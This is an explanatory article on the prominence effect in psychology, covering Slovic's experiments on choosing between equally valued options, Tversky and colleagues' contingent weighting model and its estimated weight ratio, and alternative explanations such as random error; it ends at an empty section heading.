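# The prominence effect: why direct choice favours the attribute that is easiest to justify

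## What does it mean to say that choice favours the prominent attribute?

The prominence effect is the tendency for people to give the prominent attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they, or similar people, set a price on each option or adjust one until the two are equally attractive. An attribute is any respect in which options differ, such as the price of a car or the number of patients a treatment would save. When the options trade one attribute against another, the prominent attribute is the one people regard as more important or easier to defend, and the other is the secondary attribute.

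The American psychologist Paul Slovic (1974) reported the first experiments in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) named the effect and built a theory of choice around it in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper. Researchers have since looked for the effect in consumer purchases, medicine and foreign policy.

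The effect matters because both choices and matching answers are treated as evidence of what people value. Economists infer what people value from what they buy. Slovic noted that decision analysts infer a client's preferences by asking the client to equate a gamble with a sum of money. If the two kinds of answer differ in a predictable direction, they cannot both give the right weights for the attributes.

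### Joan's two job offers

Tversky and colleagues explain the idea through Joan, who has two job offers that differ in interest and salary. With figures invented here for illustration, the interesting job pays $60,000 a year and the duller one $75,000. Joan cares more about interest than salary, so interest is the prominent attribute.

Joan first checks whether either job is better in every respect, and neither is. She then looks for a decisive advantage, a gap on one attribute so wide that the other hardly matters, and doesn't find one. She now faces a real conflict, with no clear idea of how much salary a given amount of interest is worth to her. According to Tversky and colleagues, people commonly resolve such a conflict by choosing the option that is better on the more important attribute. Joan then doesn't have to work out how to trade interest against money, and she has a reason for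 her choice that she can give to herself and to others.

Joan's approach is close to a lexicographic rule, under which a person compares the options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Someone who followed the rule strictly would take the more interesting job however much the other one paid. Joan would not go that far, since a big enough salary would have counted as a decisive advantage. The prominence effect likewise requires only that the prominent attribute get more weight in choice, not all of it.

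### Four ways of asking

In a choice, Joan sees both offers and picks one. If she has to pick, she can't say that the jobs are equally good, but she could toss a coin.

In matching, she sees both offers with one value left blank and fills it in to make them equally attractive. She might see the interesting job at $60,000 and the duller job with its salary left blank. The salary she fills in is her indifference point. The blank can be any value in the description, not just a sum of money. Tversky and colleagues give the example of finding the chance of winning $750 that is as attractive as a one in ten chance of winning $2,500.

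To price the jobs, Joan would name, for each one separately, the amount of money she would find as good as having it. The job with the higher price would count as the one she prefers. To rate them, she would give each job a score, say from 0 to 10, usually looking at it on its own, and the job with the higher score would count as preferred.

Researchers compare choice with different alternatives. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) describes the effect as a difference between choice and matching. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, compare choice with "rating or matching". Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, studied all four methods and treated each separately. This is safer because rating and matching require rather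 different mental work.

### From a matching answer to a preference

A choice shows a preference directly, whereas a matching answer is a number from which we have to infer the preference. Suppose Joan writes that the duller job would have to pay $90,000 (call this answer V), but the duller job available to her pays $75,000.

1. By her own answer, the interesting job at $60,000 is exactly as good as the duller job at $90,000.
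2. The duller job at $90,000 is better than the duller job at $75,000, because the two are alike in everything except pay.
3. The interesting job at $60,000 is therefore better than the duller job at $75,000, and Joan prefers it.

The second step assumes dominance, which means that a person prefers an option that is better in one respect and no worse in any other. The third assumes transitivity, which means that if one option is as good as a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. If Joan had written $70,000, the same steps would show that she prefers the duller job, because it would pay more than it needs to for her to find the two offers equally good. An answer of $75,000 would mean that she has no preference between them.

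Comparing the value a person states with the option's actual value shows which option they prefer. If the stated value is better than the actual one, the person prefers the other option. If it is worse, they prefer this one. For some attributes, a lower number is better. If the blank in Joan's form were the length of the journey to the duller job, for example, an answer shorter than the actual journey would show that she prefers the interesting job.

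Erlandsson and colleagues describe a medical project that would help 100 Brazilians and an equally costly one that would help Argentinians. A person must state how many Argentinians the second project would have to help to be just as attractive as the first. Someone who answers 150 favours the Brazilians, since that person needs 150 Argentinians to make up for 100 Brazilians. The answer is easy to misread as favouring the Argentinians because their number is larger.

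### What standard theory predicts, and what the prominence effect predicts

In standard choice theory, people have an order of preference before anyone asks about it, and the methods of asking only reveal it. The theory therefore requires procedure invariance, meaning that the order should stay the same whichever response mode a person uses (Selart, 1994, *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*). Tversky and colleagues compare this requirement to finding the heavier of two stones. Putting the stones on opposite sides of a pan balance should give the same answer as weighing each separately and comparing the readings.

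Let C be the share of a group who choose the interesting job, and M the share whose matching answers imply that they prefer it. Procedure invariance implies that C = M. If there is a prominence effect, C > M whenever C and M refer to the option that is better on the prominent attribute. Neither share has to be a majority. If 40% of people chose the interesting job and the matching answers of only 25% favoured it, the effect would be present even though most people chose the duller job.

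People also make careless mistakes, which could by themselves produce a gap between C and M. But if these mistakes are equally likely in both directions, they can only move a share towards one half, not past it. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation when C is above one half and M is below it.

Such a result is a preference reversal, in which the preferred option depends on how the question is asked. A single person can show one too. Suppose Joan writes $70,000 in the blank, which implies that she prefers the duller job at $75,000, but then picks the interesting job when offered both. This could happen for three reasons. She might not want more salary, other things being equal, which is hard to believe. Her preferences might be circular, which is less far-fetched, and Tversky published a paper on intransitive preferences in 1969. Or she might weight the attributes differently in choice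 and in matching, so that procedure invariance fails. The prominence effect is a claim of this last kind, namely that interest gets more weight in choice than in matching.

### Breaking a tie, or overriding a preference

Another way to set up the comparison is to test each person twice. Joan first states her V. Some time later she chooses between the interesting job at $60,000 and the duller job at exactly V, two offers that are equally good by her own account. Slovic pointed out that in most theories of choice, the probability of picking an option depends only on how much each option is worth to the person, so it should be one half when the two are worth the same. He predicted instead that people would regularly take the option that is better on the more important attribute.

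If Joan does so, she has not necessarily gone against her own values. Someone who is truly indifferent loses nothing by taking either job but still has to choose, so "take the more interesting one" may be only a tie-breaker. Slovic considered whether ease of justification is a strong and general influence on choice, or matters only when every other criterion has failed to decide. He leaned towards the stronger idea, but acknowledged that it went beyond his data.

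The prediction C > M comes from the stronger idea. Most people's indifference points will not be exactly $75,000, so most people will value one job more than the other. A gap between the shares therefore means that some of them choose the job that is worse according to the matching answers. If those answers are right, these people are worse off as a result.

How much a person loses through the prominence effect depends on how far the weights move, and choices between options of equal value cannot show this. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, concede that such choices show how widespread the effect is but not how large. Their remedy is to keep worsening the favoured option on the secondary attribute until the person switches. For Joan, an experimenter could measure the same thing by raising the salary of the duller job step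 by step. Suppose her matching answer is $70,000, but in direct choices she switches to the duller job only at $80,000.

| Salary of the duller job | Job that her matching answer favours | Job that she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $65,000 | Interesting | Interesting |
| $75,000 | Duller | Interesting |
| $85,000 | Duller | Duller |

The two methods give different answers about which job Joan takes only when the salary is between $70,000 and $80,000. The width of that range, $10,000 in this invented case, is the extra salary needed to outweigh interest when she chooses rather than matches. A small shift in weights would affect only close decisions, but a large one would lead people to pass over options they had put well ahead when answering another question.

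In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) uses the term for a more extreme case, in which part of the information draws all or most of a person's attention. The conflict then disappears and a hard decision becomes easy, as it does for voters who decide on a single issue. For Joan, the band would have no upper end, because she would have stopped weighing salary at all. This is a possible extreme of the prominence effect, but finding that C > M is not enough to establish it.

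### Importance and ease of justification

So far, "prominent" has meant both "more important" and "more defensible", and writers on the subject often switch between the two without saying so. Importance is how much an attribute matters to the person deciding, while justifiability is how easily that person can defend a choice, to herself or to others. Joan may care most about interesting work but find an extra $15,000 a year easier to explain to the partner who shares her mortgage. She will lean towards the interesting job if the more important attribute gains weight in choice, but towards the duller job if the more defensible one does. The two meanings lead to the same prediction only when the more important attribute is also the easier one to defend, as safety is for a buyer who picks the safest car.

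Slovic's original report separates importance from justifiability. His prediction refers only to importance, which he measured in one experiment by having people divide 100 points between the two attributes. Justifiability is his reason for the prediction. Tversky had argued in 1972 that people favour methods of choosing that are easy to apply and to justify, and going by the more important attribute is such a method. Slovic added that such considerations probably matter only when people choose, which would explain why choice differs from matching.

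Later definitions are less consistent. Evangelidis mentions only importance in *Preference Construction under Prominence*. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* uses "most important or salient", but salience, the quality of catching the eye, is different from both importance and justifiability. Erlandsson and colleagues first refer to the more important attribute, then a few sentences later say the effect comes from the more justifiable ones. In *Countering the Prominence Effect*, an article on national security decisions, Delaney and Slovic equate the most prominent attributes with the most defensible ones. Persson and colleagues give the clearest definition. They say that people choose the option that is better on the more important attribute, and they list defensibility and salience as possible reasons why an attribute is prominent.

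The definition of prominence affects what the evidence can support. Delaney and Slovic suggest that leaders who sincerely value foreign lives still base their decisions on security because it is easier to defend. This is a claim about justifiability, so an experiment that measures only importance provides little direct support for it.

The effect can also be made true by definition. Erlandsson and colleagues call an attribute prominent if it systematically drives choices between options that people have matched, and say that a dilemma has no prominent attribute if people choose the two options equally often. This definition is workable for sorting dilemmas, but under it no result could count against the claim that choice favours the prominent attribute. To make that claim testable, a researcher has to establish which attribute is prominent without looking at the choices, as Slovic did with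 his 100 points. Testing whether choice favours the attribute people care about most or the one they find easiest to defend also requires a measure of how easy each attribute is to defend, and pairs of options in which those are different attributes.

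## What did the first experiments find?

Slovic had people divide the 100 points as part of a series of experiments on how people choose between two equally good options. Slovic opens with a passage from Dante's *Paradise* in which someone faced with two equally attractive foods starves to death. Real people do decide, and psychologists had several ideas about how. Restle suggested in 1961 that a person ignores features of the options one at a time, in no particular order, until one option comes out ahead, which would make the result random. Shepard suggested in 1964 that the person enters a temporary state of mind, weighing the features in a way that makes one option clearly better.

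Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, describes a more orderly process. A car buyer might first rule out every car without automatic transmission, then every car above a price limit, and so on until one car is left. The more important a feature is, the more likely the buyer is to start with it. Slovic similarly predicted that people would decide by the more important attribute. To test this, he had people make pairs of options equal in value and later choose between them.

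### Baseball players and teams

Forty-one male students at the University of Michigan took part in Experiment 1. In the first session, each read descriptions of two baseball players, one with a higher batting average (roughly, the share of a player's turns at bat that end in a hit) and the other with more home runs. One number was missing, and the student filled in a value that would make the two players equally valuable to their teams. He did the same for two teams, one with a better record against the first-place team and the other with a better record against the last-place team. The missing number differed among four groups of students. Slovic mixed these questions with other judgments so that the students would have trouble remembering their answers.

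Three weeks later, the students ranked four players and four teams, including the pairs they had equated, and they repeated the rankings a week after that. If they had ranked the equated players at random, about 10 of the 41 students would have put the player with the higher batting average ahead both times, about 10 would have put the home-run hitter ahead both times, and about 20 would have changed their order. Instead, 22 put the higher batting average ahead both times, 6 put the home-run hitter ahead both times, and 13 switched. For the teams, 26 students twice favoured the better record against the first-place team, 5 twice favoured the better record against the last-place team, and 10 switched. Over both sessions, the player with the higher batting average ranked higher 70% of the time, and the team with the better record against the first-place team ranked higher 76% of the time.

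The students' choices were clearly not random. But Slovic didn't ask these 41 students which attribute they thought more important. For the players he relied on a pilot questionnaire, in which 12 of 14 people put batting average first, and for the teams he considered the answer obvious. Some of the six students who twice favoured the home-run hitter may have thought home runs more important, in which case their choices also fitted his prediction.

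### Ten pairs, with importance measured for each person

In Experiment 2, 57 women and 44 men at the University of Oregon matched the options in each of ten pairs so that they found them equally attractive. They then did an unrelated task and chose one option from each pair. A week later, they divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair to show how much each mattered to them, did another unrelated task, and chose again.

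One pair consisted of two gift packages. The first contained $10 in cash and a book of coupons worth $32, and the second contained $20 in cash and a book worth $18. One of these four amounts was left blank, and students filled it in to make the packages equally good. Suppose the $32 was missing and a student wrote $30. She later had to choose between $10 with $30 of coupons and $20 with $18 of coupons. Slovic predicted that she would choose the package with $20 in cash if she thought cash was more important than coupons.

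| Pair | Attributes in conflict | Average points for the more important attribute | First choices that went to the option better on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift packages | Cash, value of coupons | 73 | 88% |
| Baseball teams | Record against first-place team, record against last-place team | 71 | 85% |
| College applicants | Effectiveness in English, motivation | 61 | 81% |
| Secretarial applicants | Typing speed, typing accuracy | 60 | 79% |
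| Routes to work | Distance, time | 68 | 79% |
| Car tyres | Cost, tread life | 58 | 79% |
| Baseball players | Home runs, batting average | 63 | 77% |
| Readers | Speed, comprehension | 65 | 77% |
| Television commercials | Number per hour, time taken per hour | 68 | 68% |
| Athletes | Chin-ups, sit-ups | 58 | 64% |

In their first choices, people picked the option that was better on the attribute they rated as more important 78% of the time, on average. The figure was almost the same for second choices, 80% of which matched the first. People therefore settled ties fairly consistently, and most did so in the way Slovic had predicted.

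The more unequal the two attributes were in importance, the more often the more important one tended to win. Slovic reports a rank correlation of 0.52 between the two measures, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in exactly the same order. With only ten pairs, this is only suggestive, and there are clear exceptions. Tyre buyers divided their points almost evenly between cost and tread life, yet 79% of choices went to the tyre that was better on the attribute they put first. For commercials, the gap in importance was much wider, but the more important attribute won less often.

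The importance ratings are also open to doubt because people gave them a week after the first choice. A student who remembered choosing the package with more cash may have given cash more points to be consistent. Experiment 1 avoids this problem because Slovic decided in advance which attribute counted as more important, so the two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone.

### Money against cigarettes

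In both experiments, people equated the options by estimating a missing number. MacCrimmon and Siu had criticised this method in 1974 because they thought the questions were hard to answer and gave people little reason to think carefully. They preferred to infer the point of indifference from a person's choices. For Experiment 3, Slovic therefore trained 14 male students who smoked and had studied mathematics at college to draw indifference curves. An indifference curve joins the combinations of two goods, here packs of cigarettes and amounts of money, that a person finds equally attractive.

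Each student drew four curves, each starting from a reference bundle such as $4.00 and no cigarettes, or nine packs and no money. Part of his pay depended on drawing them honestly. The experimenter picked a combination at random, and the student received either that combination or the reference bundle, whichever was better according to his curve. Two or three days later, he was shown up to 24 pairs of points, each pair taken from a single curve, and chose one point from each pair. Slovic had mixed these with 24 unrelated pairs. The student took home what he had chosen from one of the pairs.

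Slovic then dropped five of the 14 students. These five seemed to overvalue whatever was in the reference bundle, so their rate of exchange between money and cigarettes depended on which one they started from. Their later choices were consistent but went in opposite directions for the two kinds of curve. Excluding them makes sense because the test requires equal options, but their results also show that careful training and real payoffs don't guarantee a sound match.

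Of the nine students who remained, five chose the option with more money in 75% to 96% of their pairs, significantly more often than chance. A sixth had one favourite bundle on each curve and otherwise always chose the option with more money. The seventh chose more cigarettes in 16 of 20 pairs. The last two had no clear pattern, and one of them said afterwards that he had been choosing at random. Overall, the nine students chose the option with more money in 141 of 204 choices (69%).

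The pattern is the same as in the other experiments, but five people out of 14 recruits is weak evidence. Slovic also assumed, without asking the students, that money was the more important attribute. The student who kept choosing cigarettes may have been choosing by the attribute that mattered most to him.

### Two objections to the design

Slovic published the work in a journal in 1975. He writes in *The Construction of Preference* that, about a decade later, Tversky saw in it the beginnings of a general theory of how the way a question is asked affects the answer. Tversky and colleagues gave two reasons why the original design could not support such a theory.

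In the first experiments, participants always did the matching task before the choice task, so they had already worked through the same tradeoff an hour or some weeks before choosing. This may have changed how they approached the choice. A student who had decided how many home runs make up for a lower batting average, for example, might return with a firmer view of which matters more. Filler tasks and long intervals make it harder to remember a number, but participants had still thought about the question.

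The result might also be only a habit for breaking ties. Erlandsson and colleagues, for example, used Slovic's design with medical projects. Between 88% and 95% of their participants gave matching answers that counted female and male patients equally, but when the same people had to choose between the two projects, over 80% helped the female patients. A rule such as "women first" might settle these ties but have no influence if one project would save more people. Lemli and Landy (2025) raise this doubt about the design in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*.

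Slovic himself saw a further difficulty. If people give the more important attribute too little weight when they match options, the options aren't really equal, and people who choose the one that is better on that attribute are choosing the better option. He tried to avoid this problem in a fourth experiment by telling people that two typists were equally able, so that they didn't have to do any matching.

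Tversky and colleagues dealt with the problems of order and ties by asking one group of people to choose and other groups to match. They then compared the shares whose answers favoured the prominent attribute. Nobody did both tasks, so an earlier matching answer could not influence anyone's choice. The choosers also all saw the same options, which had not been adjusted to be equally good for any particular person. A habit for breaking ties can affect only people who happen to find the two options equally good. If the choosers still favour the prominent attribute far more often than the matchers do, most of the difference must come from people who are not at a tie.

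This design can show that two groups differ, but not that any one person gives inconsistent answers, and the comparison works only if the groups are alike. Slovic's design avoids both problems because each person provides both answers.

### The traffic-safety problem

In the best known of the 1988 problems, Israel's transport ministry is considering two programs to reduce road deaths, which number about 600 a year. Program X would reduce deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million, and Program Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. Deaths are the prominent attribute and cost is the secondary one.

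Compared with doing nothing, X saves 100 lives at $550,000 each and Y saves 30 at $400,000 each. The decision depends on the difference between them. X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. Someone who cares only about deaths and money, and counts every life the same, should choose X if saving a life is worth more than that to them and Y if it is worth less.

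About two thirds of the people asked to choose picked Program X (the paper gives both 67% and 68%). Their choice implied that saving a life was worth at least $614,000.

Other people saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Any such answer implies a value for a life. Suppose a person writes that X should cost $40 million. She would then pay $28 million more than the cost of Y to save 70 more lives, or $400,000 a life. X actually costs $55 million, so her answer implies that she prefers Y. The table works through one invented answer for each of the four blanks.

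| Missing number | Answers that favour Program Y | Invented answer | Value of a life that it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of X | Below $55 million | $40 million | $28 million ÷ 70 = $400,000 |
| Cost of Y | Above $12 million | $25 million | $30 million ÷ 70 = $429,000 |
| Deaths under X | Below 500 | 450 | $43 million ÷ 120 = $358,000 |
| Deaths under Y | Above 570 | 590 | $43 million ÷ 90 = $478,000 |

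Only 4% of the matching answers favoured Program X, and Slovic calls the majority on the other side overwhelming. If the groups were alike, at least 63 people in every 100 would choose X even though their own matching answer would not favour it. A habit for breaking ties could explain this only if most people happened to find the two programs exactly equal at the prices the researchers had picked. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since more than half of people chose X but fewer than half of the matching answers favoured it.

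### The other problems

Tversky and colleagues used six problems of this kind, and in every one people favoured the prominent attribute more often in choice than in matching. On average, 62% of choices favoured it, compared with 24% of matching answers. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) recounts a problem that set beach pollution against the cost of cleaning it up. In that problem, 48% of 104 people chose the option that was better on pollution, while 12% of 170 people favoured it in matching. The table's figures for the remaining four problems are an estimate from these numbers that counts each problem equally.

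| Problem | Choices favouring the prominent attribute | Matching answers favouring it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic safety | 67% | 4% | 63 |
| Beach pollution | 48% | 12% | 36 |
| Remaining four, average | about 64% | about 32% | about 32 |
| All six, average | 62% | 24% | 38 |

Later writers usually quote the traffic safety problem, but its gap is much larger than the average. Without it, the average gap would still be large, at about 33 points. Almost none of the matching answers in the traffic problem favoured the option that was better on the prominent attribute, compared with about a third in the other four problems.

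The beach problem is weaker evidence on its own. Both of its shares are below 50%, and if many of the choosers had found the question hard and picked at random, their share would also have been near 48%. The argument against carelessness therefore depends on problems like traffic safety.

### Did the two groups have the same information?

The choosers in these problems saw four numbers and the matchers saw three, so the groups differed in information as well as in task. Choosers who saw that a ministry was considering a program at $55 million may have taken the price as a sign that such sums are normal in road safety, a hint that matchers who had to fill in the price did not have. The gap might then come from this difference in information, even if both groups weighed deaths against money in the same way.

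Tversky and colleagues tested this with a version that gave both groups the same information. The results fell between those of ordinary choice and ordinary matching. People with the same information still answered differently depending on the task, so the missing number can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of the explanation, since the gap became smaller. Or the gap may have shrunk because people who could see the real price while matching began to treat the task as a choice, asking whether $55 million was too much to pay.

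In April 2020, *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* (Maaravi and Heller, 2021) repeated the traffic problem with 420 adults in the United Kingdom. It replaced road deaths with deaths from the virus in a small town and kept the same figures, but in pounds. The matchers had to fill in the cost of Program X, but they first had to say whether £55 million was the right amount, so they saw all four numbers, as the choosers did. Among participants who were given no role to play, 47% of the choosers took Program X, while 98% of the matchers said that £55 million was too high.

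The gap here is about 45 points, even though both groups saw the same figures. But 47% is close to what random choice would produce, so the comparison has the same weakness as the beach problem. Maaravi and Heller take the 47% as a sign that health was still the prominent concern, but the figure can't establish that. There is some evidence that people were paying attention to the choice, because only 31% chose Program X when participants were asked to imagine themselves as treasury policymakers. However, the difference from 47% only just reached statistical significance.

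The amounts that people wrote down are harder to explain. On average, the group with no role said Program X would be as attractive as Program Y if it cost about £16.2 million. That is £4.2 million more than Y costs, or about £60,000 for each of the 70 extra lives saved. Yet Program Y costs £400,000 for each life it saves. Anyone who thinks Y is worth its price should be willing to pay far more than £4.2 million to save another 70 people.

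One explanation is that people started from the £12 million and did not adjust far enough. Slovic describes the same habit in people pricing a gamble, who seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it for the chance of winning. The adjustment is imprecise, and the starting figure strongly influences the price. If this also happened in the traffic problem, some of the gap between the groups comes from matching answers that give lives too little weight, and not only from choices that give them more. Comparing separate groups shows that the weights differ between the two tasks, but not which task shifted them.

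## How is the change in weight modelled and measured?

In Tversky and colleagues' contingent weighting model, the weight of an attribute depends on how people are asked for their preferences. In its simplest form, the model reduces the difference between choice and matching to one number, θ, which is the weight of the secondary attribute in choice divided by its weight in matching.

### From indifference curves to weights

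A graph of Joan's indifference curves has the interest of a job on the vertical axis and its salary on the horizontal axis. If procedure invariance held, a single family of curves would fit all her answers. The model instead uses two families, one for her choices and one for her matching answers. This alone explains very little, because almost any answers would fit some pair of families.

The slope of a curve is the rate at which Joan would give up interest for a little more salary. The model's next assumption is that the slope for choice is a fixed fraction of the slope for matching at the same point. The slopes themselves can vary across the graph, since Joan may care less about an extra $1,000 when she is already well paid. If there is a prominence effect, the fraction is below 1 and the curves are flatter in choice.

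The model also assumes that the values of the attributes add up. A job is worth the value of its interest plus the value of its salary, so a raise adds the same value whether the job is dull or fascinating. Together, the two assumptions mean that only the weights can change between tasks. If Joan also used a differently shaped scale for salary when she chose, the ratio of the slopes would vary with the salary.

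In the linear form, each extra unit of an attribute is worth the same as the last. A person asked by method i prefers option (a, z) to option (b, y), or is indifferent between them, when

a + θᵢ·z ≥ b + θᵢ·y

Here a and b are the options' values on the prominent attribute, and z and y are their values on the secondary one. The weight θᵢ is how many units of the prominent attribute one unit of the secondary attribute is worth under that method.

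Suppose Joan gives the interesting job 8 points for interest and the duller one 5. In the earlier example, she wrote that the duller job would have to pay $70,000 to match the interesting one, which pays $60,000, but in direct choices she switched to it only at $80,000. In matching, 3 points of interest are therefore worth $10,000, so θ(matching) is 0.3 points per $1,000. In choice, they are worth $20,000, so θ(choice) is 0.15. If the duller job pays $75,000, it scores higher than the interesting job under the matching weight but lower under the choice weight.

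| Method | Weight of $1,000 | Interesting job (8 points, $60,000) | Duller job (5 points, $75,000) | Favoured job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.3 | 8 + 18 = 26 | 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 | Duller |
| Choice | 0.15 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 5 + 11.25 = 16.25 | Interesting |

The ratio θ is θ(choice)/θ(matching), or 0.5 for Joan, so a salary gap counts half as much when she chooses as when she matches. Procedure invariance requires a θ of 1. A value below 1 indicates the prominence effect, because the secondary attribute has less weight relative to the prominent one in choice than in matching. At 0, she would be following a lexicographic rule. The ratio doesn't depend on how she scores interest. If the jobs differed by 6 points instead of 3, both weights would double and θ would still be 0.5.

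### Estimating θ from two groups

Because nobody did both tasks in the six problems of 1988, Tversky and colleagues had to estimate θ from the groups' shares. The method has three steps:

1. Find the share of choosers who took the first option, (a, z), over the second, (b, y).
2. Use the matching answers to find ŷ, the secondary value of the second option at which the same share of matchers would favour the first option.
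3. Calculate θ = (z − ŷ)/(z − y).

Suppose many people consider Joan's two offers, and their matching answers for the duller job's salary are spread evenly between $60,000 and $80,000. At the actual salary of $75,000, 25% of these answers imply a preference for the interesting job, but 62.5% of choosers take it. The duller job would have to pay only $67,500 for 62.5% of the matching answers to imply that preference. The gap between the two jobs' salaries is $15,000 when the duller job pays $75,000 and $7,500 when it pays $67,500, so θ is 0.5.

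The method works even if people disagree about how much salary matters, provided that θ is the same for everyone. The people who care least about salary in matching then also care least about it in choice. When the shares are equal, the same person is on the borderline in both tasks, and the two gaps matter equally to that person.

The estimates for the six problems were 0.82, 0.72, 0.19, 0.45, 0.86 and 0.57. All are below 1, and their average is 0.60. The traffic-safety problem had the lowest estimate, 0.19, and the other five average 0.68.

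In the traffic problem, Program X cost $43 million more than Program Y. With θ at 0.19, that difference had roughly the same effect on choice as a difference of $8 million would have on matching. For matching answers to favour X as often as choices did, Y would have had to cost about $47 million instead of $12 million. Per additional life saved, $614,000 counted against X in choice about as much as $117,000 would have in matching.

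These calculations are only illustrative, because the estimate averages over several matching groups that filled in different numbers. The estimate also includes any bias in the matching answers. If people started from Y's $12 million and adjusted too little, θ would be too low a measure of how far choice departs from what they value.

### One ratio for everyone

The model allows people to have different weights but assumes that the weights all shift by the same proportion. Group shares can hide the fact that some people's weights shift much more than others'. Suppose half of the people considering Joan's offers ignore salary when they choose, while the other half choose as their matching answers imply. The table compares this mixed group with one in which everyone has a θ of 0.5. Matching answers are spread evenly between $60,000 and $80,000 in both groups.

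| Salary of the duller job | Matching answers favouring the interesting job | Choices of the interesting job if everyone has θ = 0.5 | Choices of the interesting job if half ignore salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| $75,000 | 25% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| $90,000 | 0% | 25% | 50% |

At $75,000, the shares are close to the averages for the six real problems, 24% in matching and 62% in choice. We therefore can't tell from those averages whether most people shifted their weights somewhat or half of them used a lexicographic rule. The two groups differ only when the duller job pays more than anyone asked for in matching. Raising its salary further would then persuade more people to choose it in the first group but not in the second.

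*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* examines the same difficulty in political science experiments, where people choose between candidates described by several attributes. Its analysis of individual strategies shows that differences between people can affect conclusions about an attribute's importance to the whole group.

The gap between shares is a poor measure of the size of the effect because it depends on how many people are close to switching, as well as on how far their weights move. In the table, with θ fixed at 0.5, the gap is 5 percentage points when the duller job pays $62,000 and 37.5 points when it pays $75,000.

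### Random error

Random mistakes can't push one person's answers past an even split, but *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can push a group's answers past it if the group's members differ.

Suppose 70 people in 100 slightly prefer the interesting job and 30 strongly prefer the duller one. If nobody makes a mistake when choosing, 70% choose the interesting job. Matching is harder, so suppose the 70 people with a slight preference give an answer that fits their preference only 60% of the time, while the other 30 never make a mistake. Only 42% of matching answers favour the interesting job, so C is above one half and M is below it, although nobody's weights have changed. This kind of reversal is therefore weaker evidence against carelessness than it first appears.

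Random error can explain only a limited difference between choice and matching. The most basic assumption of O'Donoghue and colleagues is that a person who favours an option more than half the time in one task also does so in the other. In the traffic problem, only 4% of matching answers favoured Program X. Under this assumption, at most 8% of people could really prefer X, because each of them would favour it in at least half of their matching answers. Even if all of them chose X and everyone else chose it half the time, X would get only 54% of choices, but it got about two thirds.

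By the same reasoning, random error can't produce a gap of more than 50 points, so it can't explain the traffic gap of 63 points. It could produce gaps as large as the 36 points in the beach problem and the average of about 32 points in the other four problems. But it would have to favour the prominent attribute by chance in all five, which seems unlikely.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested their approach on choices between safer and riskier gambles. Even under their strongest assumptions about people and errors, group shares were statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments. When the researchers had choices and valuations from the same people, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings. However, people were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in only about half of the groupings. These results show why an experiment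 to estimate θ should get both answers from each person, but they concern risk, so they don't show that θ is 1 in the traffic problem.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) explains preference reversals without any change in weights. In its model, people have fixed preferences but find some options hard to compare with prices, so their valuations move towards the middle of the range of prices offered. Direct choices are also noisy but have no consistent bias. In the paper's experiments, the usual reversals between gambles disappeared when people valued a gamble by stating an equally good chance of winning instead of an equally good sum of money.

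The regularities they explain don't include the prominence effect, but their result is a reason not to assume, as the traffic estimate of 0.19 does, that all matching questions are one method with one weight.

### The interlocking condition

Tversky and colleagues' model also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the linear form. This prediction, the interlocking condition, is that differences within an attribute keep the same order of size in choice and matching. Suppose that when Joan chooses, a raise from $60,000 to $70,000 makes up for a bigger drop in how interesting the job is than a raise from $90,000 to $100,000 does. The first raise must then also make up for a bigger drop than the second when she matches. A lower weight on salary shrinks all salary differences in the same proportion, so it can't change which of two is larger.

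If the order changed, a shift in weights could not fully explain the change. People would also have to value the levels of an attribute differently in the two tasks, or combine the attributes by a different rule, and no single θ would describe the difference.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, found differences between ratings and prices of gambles that a change in weight could not fully explain. Students at Berkeley either rated how attractive each gamble was or stated the most they would pay to play it. In one set of gambles, a 94% chance of winning $3 got a higher average rating than a 5% chance of winning $56.70 (55 against 42 on a scale from 0 to 80), but a lower average price ($2.03 against $3.12). This reversal could be explained if people gave more weight to the amount of money when pricing. But that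 could not explain why raising the prize from $17.50 to $56.70 mattered more than raising it from $3 to $9.70 in the ratings, and less in the prices. The order of differences between probabilities also changed between ratings and prices.

Mellers and colleagues concluded that people add the value of the prize to the value of the chance when they rate a gamble, but multiply the two when they price it. They estimated that the value of the prize rises from 1.54 to 3.99 between $3 and $9.70, and from 5.81 to 11.67 between $17.50 and $56.70. These values are the same in both tasks, but which increase is larger depends on how people combine them. The second is larger if they add (5.86 against 2.45), but the first is larger if they multiply, because it makes the value 2.6 times as great, while the second doubles it.

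This is strong evidence against applying the contingent weighting model to ratings and prices of gambles, but weaker evidence against using it for choice and matching, which the experiment didn't compare. Multiplying a prize by the chance of winning it makes obvious sense, but multiplying road deaths by public money doesn't.

In a related experiment, reported in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) had students choose between gambles and state how strongly they preferred the one they chose. The answers fitted a model in which an attribute's weight depends on how much the two gambles differ on it. If choices between jobs or safety programs work the same way, θ could vary from one pair of options to another, and an estimate from one pair would be a poor guide to θ for another.

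### More than two attributes

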